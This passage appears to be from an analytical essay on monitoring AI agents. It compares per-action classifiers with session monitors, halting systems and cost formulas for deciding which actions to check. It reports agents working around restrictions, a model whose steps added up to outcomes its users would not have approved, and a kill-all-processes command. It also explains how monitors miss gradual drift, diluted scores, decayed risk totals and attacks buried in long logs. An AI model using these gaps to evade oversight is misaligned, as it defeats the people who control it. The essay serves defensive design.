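In a two-week project that allows a closer comparison, Apollo tested auto mode for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it protects. But the attacks differed from Watcher's test cases, so the similar figures don't show that the two monitors are equally good.

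The companies disagree about what a checker should read. Apollo found that removing the agent's own messages made its monitor worse, while Anthropic found that including them, together with tool outputs, made its classifier worse. Their different test cases may explain this, since an agent's messages can reveal a bad plan or make an overreach sound reasonable. Apollo also leaves out most tool outputs, mainly to save money and time, and accepts a slight loss of accuracy.

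Watcher caught every test action at severity 9 and 10, so all its high-severity misses were at severity 8. Apollo's examples at that level include starting a second agent with broad permissions and no monitoring. Such an action may do little damage itself, but it weakens control over later actions.

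## Long-running agents: sequences that single-action checks pass

Suppose an agent copies a customer list into a shared folder and later makes a shared folder public. Both actions are routine, and a per-action check could reasonably give each a danger score of 0.1. Nothing bad has happened if these were two different folders, but if they were the same folder, the agent has published the customer list.

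Both sessions have the same scores, so no rule that uses only the scores, such as the mean, the maximum or a running total, can tell the leak from the harmless session. A better way of combining scores can keep averaging from hiding one high score, but it doesn't help here because no action in the leak scored high.

### The case against checking actions one at a time

Long sessions give an agent more room to do harm in small steps. Apollo's monitor never blocks actions that it rates at severity 1 to 3, so an agent could take hundreds of them, each slightly outside its task. Knight Capital's orders were each an ordinary size too, but Knight could have added up their dollar value. An agent's actions can't be added up that way, because reading an extra folder, keeping a login for later and adding a user to a group have no common unit.

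A long-running agent can also keep trying after a refusal, and each retry is another chance for the check to fail. Later attempts may succeed more often, because a model that works over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns. A reviewer who sees the whole session can treat the repeated attempts themselves as evidence. OpenAI argues that a monitor should assess "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" as well as whether each action is allowed.

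This argument is weaker against a per-action check that reads the session's history. *HARDE*'s model, for example, reads the session so far before it evaluates the next action, so it could detect that the folder about to become public contains the customer list. But such a check still evaluates one step at a time, and a gradual overreach can pass because each step goes only a little further than the last. Reading the history before every action also takes a lot of compute. Over 1,000 actions, a check that starts from the beginning each time reads about 500 times as much text as one that reads the finished log once, unless it can reuse its earlier computation.

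### OpenAI's session monitors

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, its most capable model at the time, to monitor 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor had access to everything an agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, and sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It had found agents working around restrictions to finish their tasks, but no real cases of sabotage or scheming. A review within 30 minutes is fast enough to discover a pattern of behaviour, but too slow to stop something like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

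On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. It did so after the model took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to outcomes its users would not have approved. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better, because it had found that its models forgot them more in long sessions. By December, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company was using monitoring and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests to measure how well its models behave.

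OpenAI also built a monitor that checks a session as it develops for signs that the agent is getting around a user's limit or a security boundary. The monitor can interrupt a harmful sequence before its last step by pausing the session and alerting the user, who reviews the agent's actions and decides whether to let it continue.

The final decision is like the one a Citigroup trader faced with a soft block, which the trader could dismiss. Here the agent, not the user, made the mistake, so the user may recognise it more easily. But alarm fatigue could still make users careless. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

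Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal environments where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. OpenAI gave no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Every environment had already produced misbehaviour, so the test could not measure how often the monitor interrupts harmless work. The model also acts differently from run to run, and OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly, so a replay did not necessarily repeat the original misbehaviour.

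One of the misses raises doubts about the severity ratings. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out and did nothing. That may be why it got a low rating, but a blocking check has to judge a command by what it could do. A monitor that reads the whole session can still miss a single dangerous command, so per-action review remains necessary.

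Several weeks after the model's return, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes broader tests of its monitoring system that used recorded incidents, simulated attacks and current internal traffic.

### What single-step scores can reveal

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, tested whether scores for single steps can identify sessions that go wrong gradually. They built 108 pairs of short sessions. Both sessions in a pair begin the same way, but in one the agent does what the user asked, while in the other it uses ordinary system tools for a harmful purpose such as copying data out or deleting logs.

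Three language models scored every step in nine ways, such as how much a command changes the system or whether it follows from earlier commands. The researchers evaluated these scores by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. The best step score had an AUC of 73.49%. The researchers then had the models rate how far each session strayed from the agent's role, the user's goal and the available evidence, and scored each session by the step that strayed furthest. This raised the AUC to between 97.45% and 98.86%.

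Part of the gap comes from the labels. He and colleagues labeled every step of a harmful session harmful, including the steps before the agent changed course, which match those in the harmless session. If the change came halfway through on average, a perfect step score would rank the later half of these steps above all harmless ones but the earlier half no better than chance, giving an AUC of about 75%. The prompts for the step scores also generally left out the user's request, which auto mode's classifier does receive. The 73.49% is therefore weak evidence of the best a per-action check could do.

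The successful method takes the maximum of scores that already reflect the task instead of averaging them, so knowing what the user asked for may matter more than how the scores are combined.

He and colleagues also built a monitor that works during a session. At each step, a language model describes how the action relates to the task, and fixed formulas turn this description into a deviation score u. The monitor adds the scores to a total that fades over time:

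new total = γ × old total + u

The monitor raises an alarm if either the newest score or the running total crosses its own threshold. With γ = 0.9, for example, a steady deviation of 0.1 would gradually build up to a total of 1. Factory engineers combine the same two kinds of check when they add a Shewhart limit on single readings to a CUSUM's accumulating score.

They tested it on 248 sessions involving desktop tasks, financial documents and hospital records. With the two larger language models, it left at least 95.8% of harmless sessions unflagged in every setting. Its F1 score, which balances the share of drifting sessions caught against the share of alarms that are correct, was above 93%.

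The monitor did much worse when an agent carried on after finishing its task or only appeared to check its evidence. Across nine combinations of model and task, the median F1 for these sessions was 18.2%. General safety judges scored near zero on them whether they read one step, three steps or the complete record, because they looked for general risk and had no clear account of what the user had authorised. In the tests on coding agents, stating the user's limits also helped checkers more than giving them extra information.

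These sessions averaged about eight steps, and the paired ones about five, far fewer than an agent takes in a day. Long logs create other problems. In the bank-transfer tests, standard monitors rated long harmless sessions as more suspicious than malicious ones.

### Why a percentile can ignore a catastrophe

A designer who finds the mean too insensitive and the maximum too prone to false alarms might choose a percentile. About 95% of the actions in a session score at or below its 95th percentile, so a few high scores can't cause an alarm, whether they come from scoring errors or from catastrophic actions.

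In the session with 199 harmless actions and one deleted database, the deletion raises the mean by 0.005 but leaves the 95th percentile at 0.02, the same as if the agent had deleted nothing. Because the deletion doesn't change the percentile, lowering the threshold or using a danger score with no upper limit would not help.

The next table shows how many actions must get the maximum score of 1 before each rule exceeds a threshold of 0.30, if every other action scores 0.02.

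| Rule | 20 actions | 200 actions | 2,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 58 | 572 |
| 95th percentile | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| 99th percentile | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A percentile that works in a short test may fail in a long session. The 99th percentile detects one deletion among 20 actions but misses 20 deletions among 2,000. A rule that triggers after a fixed number of high scores at least doesn't allow more of them as the session grows.

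None of the four rules would detect that the agent had published the customer list, since neither action scored above 0.1. A reviewer that reads the whole sequence could detect it, because it would see which folder the agent used in each action.

### From every token to an investigator

In August 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the change to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The new monitoring also covered Astra's other work with tools.

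Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The investigators use more computation at each stage and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence. By October the system had four automated layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI calls the layers activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation.

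The later stages of a cascade depend on the first, so a sequence of individually acceptable actions may never reach the investigators. Whether the classifiers would detect the leaked customer list depends on their training. Sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the investigators would help show what the first stage misses.

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use to produce output, a much larger overhead than Apollo reports for Watcher. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, so the effect on the company's overall costs is unknown.

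Investigators can also wrongly clear a case that the first stage caught. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this risk in ordinary security monitoring. Canale simulated a company with 200 staff, 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day, then added 26 types of attack. An attack might begin with a stolen login, continue with a change to a running program and end with a large data transfer, and no single event would prove that an attack had occurred. He judged most designs by how many attacks they found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day.

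Several of the designs keep a risk score for each person, device or service. A suspicious event of weight w changes the score as follows:

new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

Three events, each with a weight of 0.35, raise the risk score to 0.35, 0.58 and then 0.73, which is above the alarm level of 0.7. Ordinary events can't lower the score, but it halves every six hours. If the attacker waits twelve hours between events of this weight, the score never rises above 0.42.

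With the same suspicious events, passing some of the risk on to connected people, devices and services raised the detection rate for multi-layer attacks from 62% to 81%. Much of the value of reading a sequence therefore came from knowing which events were related.

A language model added to review the alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed, but it also cleared 31–44% of the attacks. Canale got better results with a fixed rule that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts, so the model could not clear them. With Gemini 4 reviewing the rest, this system kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day. The model cleared none of the 25 attacks it decided on, though it cleared four in new simulations. The system detected only 17% of attacks of types it had not been tuned on. These figures are probably optimistic for a real company, because the simulation had complete logs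 and reliable records of who owned each device.

### The time from harm to halt

The share of attacks a monitor finds doesn't measure how quickly it finds them. Suppose one monitor checks each event as it arrives, and another applies the same rules to the same events once an hour. Both find the same attacks, but an event waits half an hour on average before the hourly monitor checks it. With five-minute batches, the average wait is two and a half minutes.

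At Modgil's median of one action every 1.5 seconds, an agent takes 100 actions in two and a half minutes and 1,200 in half an hour.

People add further delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A hospital alarm, by contrast, may go unanswered. If the alert and the investigation each took the full 30 minutes, a fast agent could still take another 2,400 actions after the monitor first detected a problem.

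In November, OpenAI described a faster way to carry out the stop itself. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job it wants to stop.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
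3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software keeps temporary copies of these permissions. OpenAI is trying to make it immediate. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to detect a problem and decide what to do. If the alert and the investigation took an hour, the halt would account for about 1% of the total delay. Monitors can also pause a job without waiting for people when the risk is high enough, but detection still takes time. Even an immediate decision would leave the agent up to 35 seconds, almost four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. Refusing further output also doesn't recall a command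 the model has already sent.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview published on 18 November, therefore combines monitoring with isolated environments and safeguards that block actions. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. A single detection is enough to stop the job, so the system does not have to wait for a suspicious pattern.

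Businesses that build agents on OpenAI's models get a more limited version of session monitoring. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent keeps working. The system can stop some conversations automatically, but for others it only sends an alert. It doesn't cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface. An action may finish before the monitor flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

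## Deciding when to check each action

An agent may take thousands of actions, too many for anyone to approve them all. Every check takes time and effort, but it helps only when it stops one of the rare actions that would have done serious harm. A designer can choose which actions to check by comparing the harm a check is expected to prevent with the time and effort it is expected to take.

### The break-even loss

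A blocking check on an action pays when

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

Here p is the chance that the action is catastrophic, r is the share of catastrophic actions that the check catches, and L is the loss from one catastrophe. The term c is the loss from running the check, f is the check's false-positive rate, and B is the loss from blocking a harmless action.

For a classifier like auto mode's, r is 0.83 and f is 0.004, the rates that Anthropic measured in March 2026. The other inputs here are invented: p is one in a million, c is $0.002, and B is $1 for the retry after a false block. The right-hand side comes to $0.006, so the check pays if L exceeds

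0.006/(0.000001 × 0.83) ≈ $7,200

The classifier has to check about 1.2 million actions to prevent one catastrophe. That costs $2,400 in checks and $4,800 in false blocks, or $7,200 in total. Losing a customer database would probably cost far more, so checking each action is worthwhile even though almost every block is a mistake.

Suppose a person reviews each action at a cost of $2, another invented figure, and catches 13.6% of catastrophes, the same share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's study. Even if the reviewer never refuses a harmless action, the break-even loss is about $14.7 million, roughly 2,000 times the classifier's. Most of that gap comes from the price of the review, because a perfect reviewer at the same price would still have a break-even loss of $2 million.

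Both results depend heavily on p:

| Chance that an action is catastrophic | Break-even loss, classifier | Break-even loss, person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $7 | $14,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $720 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | $7,200 | $14.7 million |
| 1 in 100 million | $720,000 | $1.5 billion |

Designers rarely know p. If an agent has taken n independent actions without a catastrophe, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophes in n actions. After a million actions without a catastrophe, p is probably below three in a million, but it could be a thousand times lower. The break-even loss for the classifier would be $2,400 at three in a million and $2.4 million at the lower rate. The uncertainty in r matters much less. If the true miss rate is anywhere from 9% to 30%, the break-even loss at one in a million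 stays between $6,600 and $8,600.

L is hard to estimate too. Apollo Research writes that putting a cost on a particular bad action is complicated, which makes it hard for customers to judge what Apollo's monitor is worth. A designer can still use a rough lower limit for L. If losing a database would cost at least $1 million, the classifier is worth its cost whenever p is above one in 138 million, so the designer only has to decide whether p is higher than that.

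### Acting on the result of a check

A check that gives a probability, instead of just "allow" or "block", still needs a threshold. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general rule, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. If q is the probability of catastrophe after the check, blocking is cheaper when

q > B/(B + L)

With B = $1 and L = $1 million, the agent should not go ahead if q is above about one in a million.

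The cost of a false block can also grow with the stakes. In Elkan's example of card payments, a bank earns 2% of each legitimate payment it approves and loses the full amount of each fraudulent one. Refusing a payment costs the bank $20 if the payment was legitimate and gains it $20 if it was fraudulent. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 3.8%. The threshold never falls below about 2%, because refusing a larger legitimate payment also loses the bank a larger fee. Wrongly blocking an agent's action may likewise cost more when the stakes are higher. If the classifier blocks an urgent repair to a live system and the delay costs $1,000, the break-even loss rises from $7,200 to $4.8 million.

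When the possible loss is very large, passing an imperfect check may not be enough to justify an action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which studies agents that rely on stored information, proves that such a check is worth running only in a middle range of stakes. Above that range, the agent should not act even if the action passes the check. In the worked example, an action that the classifier allows still has about a one in 5.9 million chance of being catastrophic. If skipping the action costs $1, the agent should skip it whenever L exceeds $5.9 million.

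If the action is too useful to give up, the designer can reduce the loss instead, for example by keeping a separate backup or allowing an undo period, such as Railway's 48-hour window.

### Which actions need their own check

A blocking check is most valuable when the harm would be done before a slower monitor could respond. L should therefore include only the loss that the slower monitor could not prevent. Suppose an exposed folder costs a company $1,000 an hour and an existing monitor closes it within 30 minutes. A blocking check would save at most $500, far below the classifier's break-even loss of $7,200. If an agent deletes a database that has no backup, L is the full loss because the existing monitor can't prevent any of it.

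Redwood Research's *Blocking live failures with synchronous monitors* adds that a delayed monitor can work just as well if there is a grace period before the harm begins. Apollo applies similar reasoning to Watcher, which blocks an agent from sending private data to the public internet but leaves ordinary security flaws in new code to a later review, before the code is used.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* gives examples for the three factors in its framework. The last column below shows which input to the inequality each factor mainly affects.

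| Factor | Stronger detection needed | Weaker detection may do | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Using sensitive financial data, altering critical systems | Scheduling, summarising text | L |
| Reversibility | Making payments, deleting data, sending messages | Working in a test environment | L |
| Affordances (what the agent can do) | Choosing and combining tools freely, keeping memory between sessions | Following a fixed workflow with set tools | p |

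The framework doesn't weight the factors, so it can't settle every case. Irreversible harm justifies a check only if the loss is large enough. An agent can't take back a message, for instance, but if it sends hundreds of routine reminders a day, a mistake in one may do almost no harm.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated different ways of choosing which actions to check, all using the same amount of computing. With no checks, 32.8% of simulated sessions included a seriously harmful error. Giving the strongest checks to the actions most likely to fail cut this to 14.8%, and ranking actions by probability times consequence cut it to 5.8%. The paper's own controller, which also weighs the resources each type of check uses, cut it to 7.0% but sent fewer actions to a person (8.7% compared with 12.6%).

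The type of check mattered as much as the choice of which actions to check. The controller could test reversible changes in an isolated copy and send irreversible ones to a person. When Zhang and colleagues limited it to a simple verification step, the share of harmful sessions rose to 15.5%. However, they assumed that human approval prevents 96% of failures, a much higher share than Anthropic's testers caught. The simulation therefore probably overstates the benefit of asking people.

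The danger also has to be visible in the action or in the context that the checker reads. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives a limit for any monitor that reads a single record:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of violations blocked and the share of harmless cases approved, so guessing gives 50%. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the harmful and harmless records differ, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if they never overlap.

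For example, an assistant may give a customer somebody else's delivery address. If that address is as plausible as the right one, a monitor can't detect the leak from the reply alone, and nine language models that tried did no better than chance. Xu then let some models compare the reply with a second run in which the other customer's data had changed. Their accuracy rose to 90.0% when they were given an explicit rule for the comparison.

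Models may miss even an obvious error. A 20-line program could detect every case in which the assistant gave a blood type as the delivery address, but the models averaged 60.9%. Telling them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average to 83.8%. A designer therefore has to measure r even for dangers that look easy to spot.

Finally, the number of actions to check must be manageable. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex limits this number. Most actions run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can change, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 needed review and the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials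 and asked the user about the other three. If human review cost $2 per action, checking all 10,000 would cost $20,000, while checking only those three would cost $6.

If all the dangerous actions were among those 720, checking only them would multiply p for each checked action by about 14 and lower the classifier's break-even loss from $7,200 to about $520. But the reviewer would never check a harmful action that the sandbox allowed. It also missed 9.7% of artificial cases in which an agent took a dangerous step beyond its task.

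Asking people for permission too often can lead them to turn the checks off. Anthropic found that users started 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions with permission checks switched off, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python".

### When averaging is the better choice

Averaging works well when each action gives only weak evidence. For example, an agent stuck in a loop may repeat a command that would be reasonable to run once. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a monitor that learns what healthy sessions look like and adds up small departures from them using a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Across 2,823 sessions, it caught 71% of failures with false alarms limited to 5%. The monitor takes microseconds per step, whereas having a second language model judge every step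 would cost more than running the agent.

Harm can also build up from actions that are each too small to matter. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who controls a server and hides a model's parameters in its ordinary replies. Each reply can carry only a tiny part of the model, and one unusual token proves little because language models choose tokens partly at random. The researchers' method compares the tokens with those the model should have produced, which limits how much an attacker can hide without detection. They estimate that with this check, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

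A rate limit works here because the thief needs nearly the whole model. It works less well if the theft is fast. Rinberg and colleagues warn that thousands of compromised servers, each leaking a small part, could finish the theft before anyone could respond.

Averages are also useful for small, recoverable mistakes. Suppose 2% of an agent's edits contain an error that costs $0.20 to undo. Checking an edit with the classifier in the worked example would cost $0.006 and prevent an expected loss of about $0.003, so it would cost more than it saved. But the company would still want to know if the error rate doubled to 4%, because something might be wrong with the agent. Over 500 edits, chance moves a 2% rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, so the average would show the change clearly. The EU likewise uses an average to judge how well a payment provider controls fraud, and a separate ceiling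 to limit the loss from one payment.

### Combining limits and averages

If an agent can both delete a database and drift slowly from its task, its monitor needs a limit on single actions as well as on the average, like the combined control charts used in factories. Both rules can raise false alarms, so the designer has to divide the acceptable rate between them. For example, a designer who accepts a false alarm in 5% of harmless 200-action sessions could allow each rule to raise one in 2.5% of them. The total then can't exceed 5%, even if the two rules raise their false alarms in different sessions.

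Sharing the budget makes the limit on single actions only slightly less sensitive. With the full 5%, the limit can flag one harmless action in 3,900, and with half of that, one in 7,900. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the limit rises from 3.5 to 3.7 standard deviations. A designer who fears sudden catastrophes more than slow drift can give the single-action limit more than half of the budget.

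Real scores are rarely normal or independent, so setting the thresholds from recorded sessions is safer. The designer replays 1,000 harmless sessions of typical length and notes the highest single score and the highest average in each. If each rule may interrupt 2.5% of sessions, the designer sets its threshold so that 25 of the 1,000 sessions exceed it. The same method works for several windows at once, such as 1, 10 and 100 actions, if the allowed interruptions are divided among them.

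If too many harmless sessions contain the maximum possible score, no threshold will work, but the limit can still serve as the first stage of a cascade.

A running total can also direct checks to the wrong actions. In the *CASEL* simulation, adding a risk budget for each session raised the share of harmful sessions from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once a session had used up its budget, the controller used stronger checks on low-risk actions. But the simulation didn't include harms that arise only from a combination of actions, so it couldn't show the main advantage of a running total.

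Severity weighting is another way to keep an average from hiding a catastrophe. The monitor multiplies each danger score by the possible loss before averaging. In the session with 199 harmless actions and one deleted database, suppose the harmless actions have a weight of 1 and the deletion has a weight of 1,000. The mean becomes

(199 × 0.02 + 1,000 × 1)/200 ≈ 5.0

The weighted mean is far above the threshold of 0.30, whereas the unweighted mean was 0.025. The weights have to reflect how much worse a catastrophe is. If the designer used a scale from 1 to 10 and gave the deletion a weight of 10, the mean would be only 0.07 and the monitor would still miss it.

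Large weights also make scoring errors more serious. A harmless action on the same database with a score of 0.1 would raise the mean to 0.52 and cause a false alarm. Severity weighting fixes dilution, but the alarm still comes too late if the monitor calculates the average after the deletion.

Results from language-model classifiers support the objection that no single rule for combining scores suits every threat. Averages worked best for high-stakes conversations, while short windows worked best for attacks hidden in long prompts. But a designer can run several rules together. Even if 100 rules shared the 5% budget equally, the limit on single actions would rise only to about 4.6 standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores. Xu cites a test of a group of monitors, including one that looked for suspicious build-up across code changes. The group cut the escape rate for gradual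 attacks from 93% to 47%.

A 200-action mean is still unsuitable for detecting a catastrophe caused by a single action, despite the objection. But the objection does mean that a designer has to anticipate each threat. No combination of rules will help if the scores contain no sign of the harm, as with the leaked customer list.

### Planting a severe action to test the monitor

A designer can test whether a monitor hides single catastrophes by planting one in a recorded session:

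1. Collect harmless sessions of different lengths, such as 20, 200 and 2,000 actions.
2. Copy each session and add one severe action near the start, middle or end of the copy, without running it.
3. Run the monitor on both versions with the thresholds it will have in real use.
4. Record the planted action's own score and the time of any alarm.

If the planted action scores high but the monitor raises no alarm, averaging has probably diluted the score. If the action scores low, the problem is in the scorer, and combining scores differently won't fix it.

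The clean copies matter because a monitor that flags nearly everything will also flag most planted actions. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors, such as a tenfold overdose, in 416 records of AI agents working with patient data. Six language models judged each faulty record and its correct original separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 89% of the records with the most severe errors but also 56% of the correct records, and overall they couldn't distinguish faulty records from correct ones.

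The test should report misses separately for each level of severity. On Anthropic's scale from 0 to 10, for example, deleting rows from a live database is a 7 and irreversible harm to the whole company is a 10. The test should also report each monitor's results separately. Ghafouri's six judges, when given the full record including the agent's reasoning, missed 6% of the most severe errors on average, but all of these misses came from one judge, which missed four of the 12.

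Twelve planted actions are too few to show that a monitor is reliable. A monitor that catches all 12 could still have a true miss rate as high as 22% (the 95% upper confidence bound). To show that the rate is below 5%, a designer needs about 60 planted actions at that severity and session length, with no misses.

Even a monitor that doesn't average needs to be tested on long logs. *Classifier context rot* describes tests in which language models looked for dangerous actions in coding agents' logs. After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original logs. The attack's position in the log also mattered. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, a model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of attacks. Reviewing the session more often helped, because the monitor then saw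 the action while it was still recent.

Designers should report detection delay in both seconds and actions, along with the share of alarms that came early enough to prevent the harm. An average delay can hide a few alarms that were far too late.

They should also report false alarms per session, because a monitor with a low rate per action can still interrupt many long sessions. Counting by step or by session can also change other results. In one dataset examined by *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), harmful sessions contributed an average of 7.29 steps each and harmless ones 1.65. A monitor's F1 score was 0.902 when every step counted equally but 0.719 when every session did.

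Planted actions may be easier to detect than real ones, since they can look out of place in the session. The test also can't measure p, because the tester decides how often a catastrophe occurs. To measure p, a company needs records of what its agents attempt in real use, including blocked actions.
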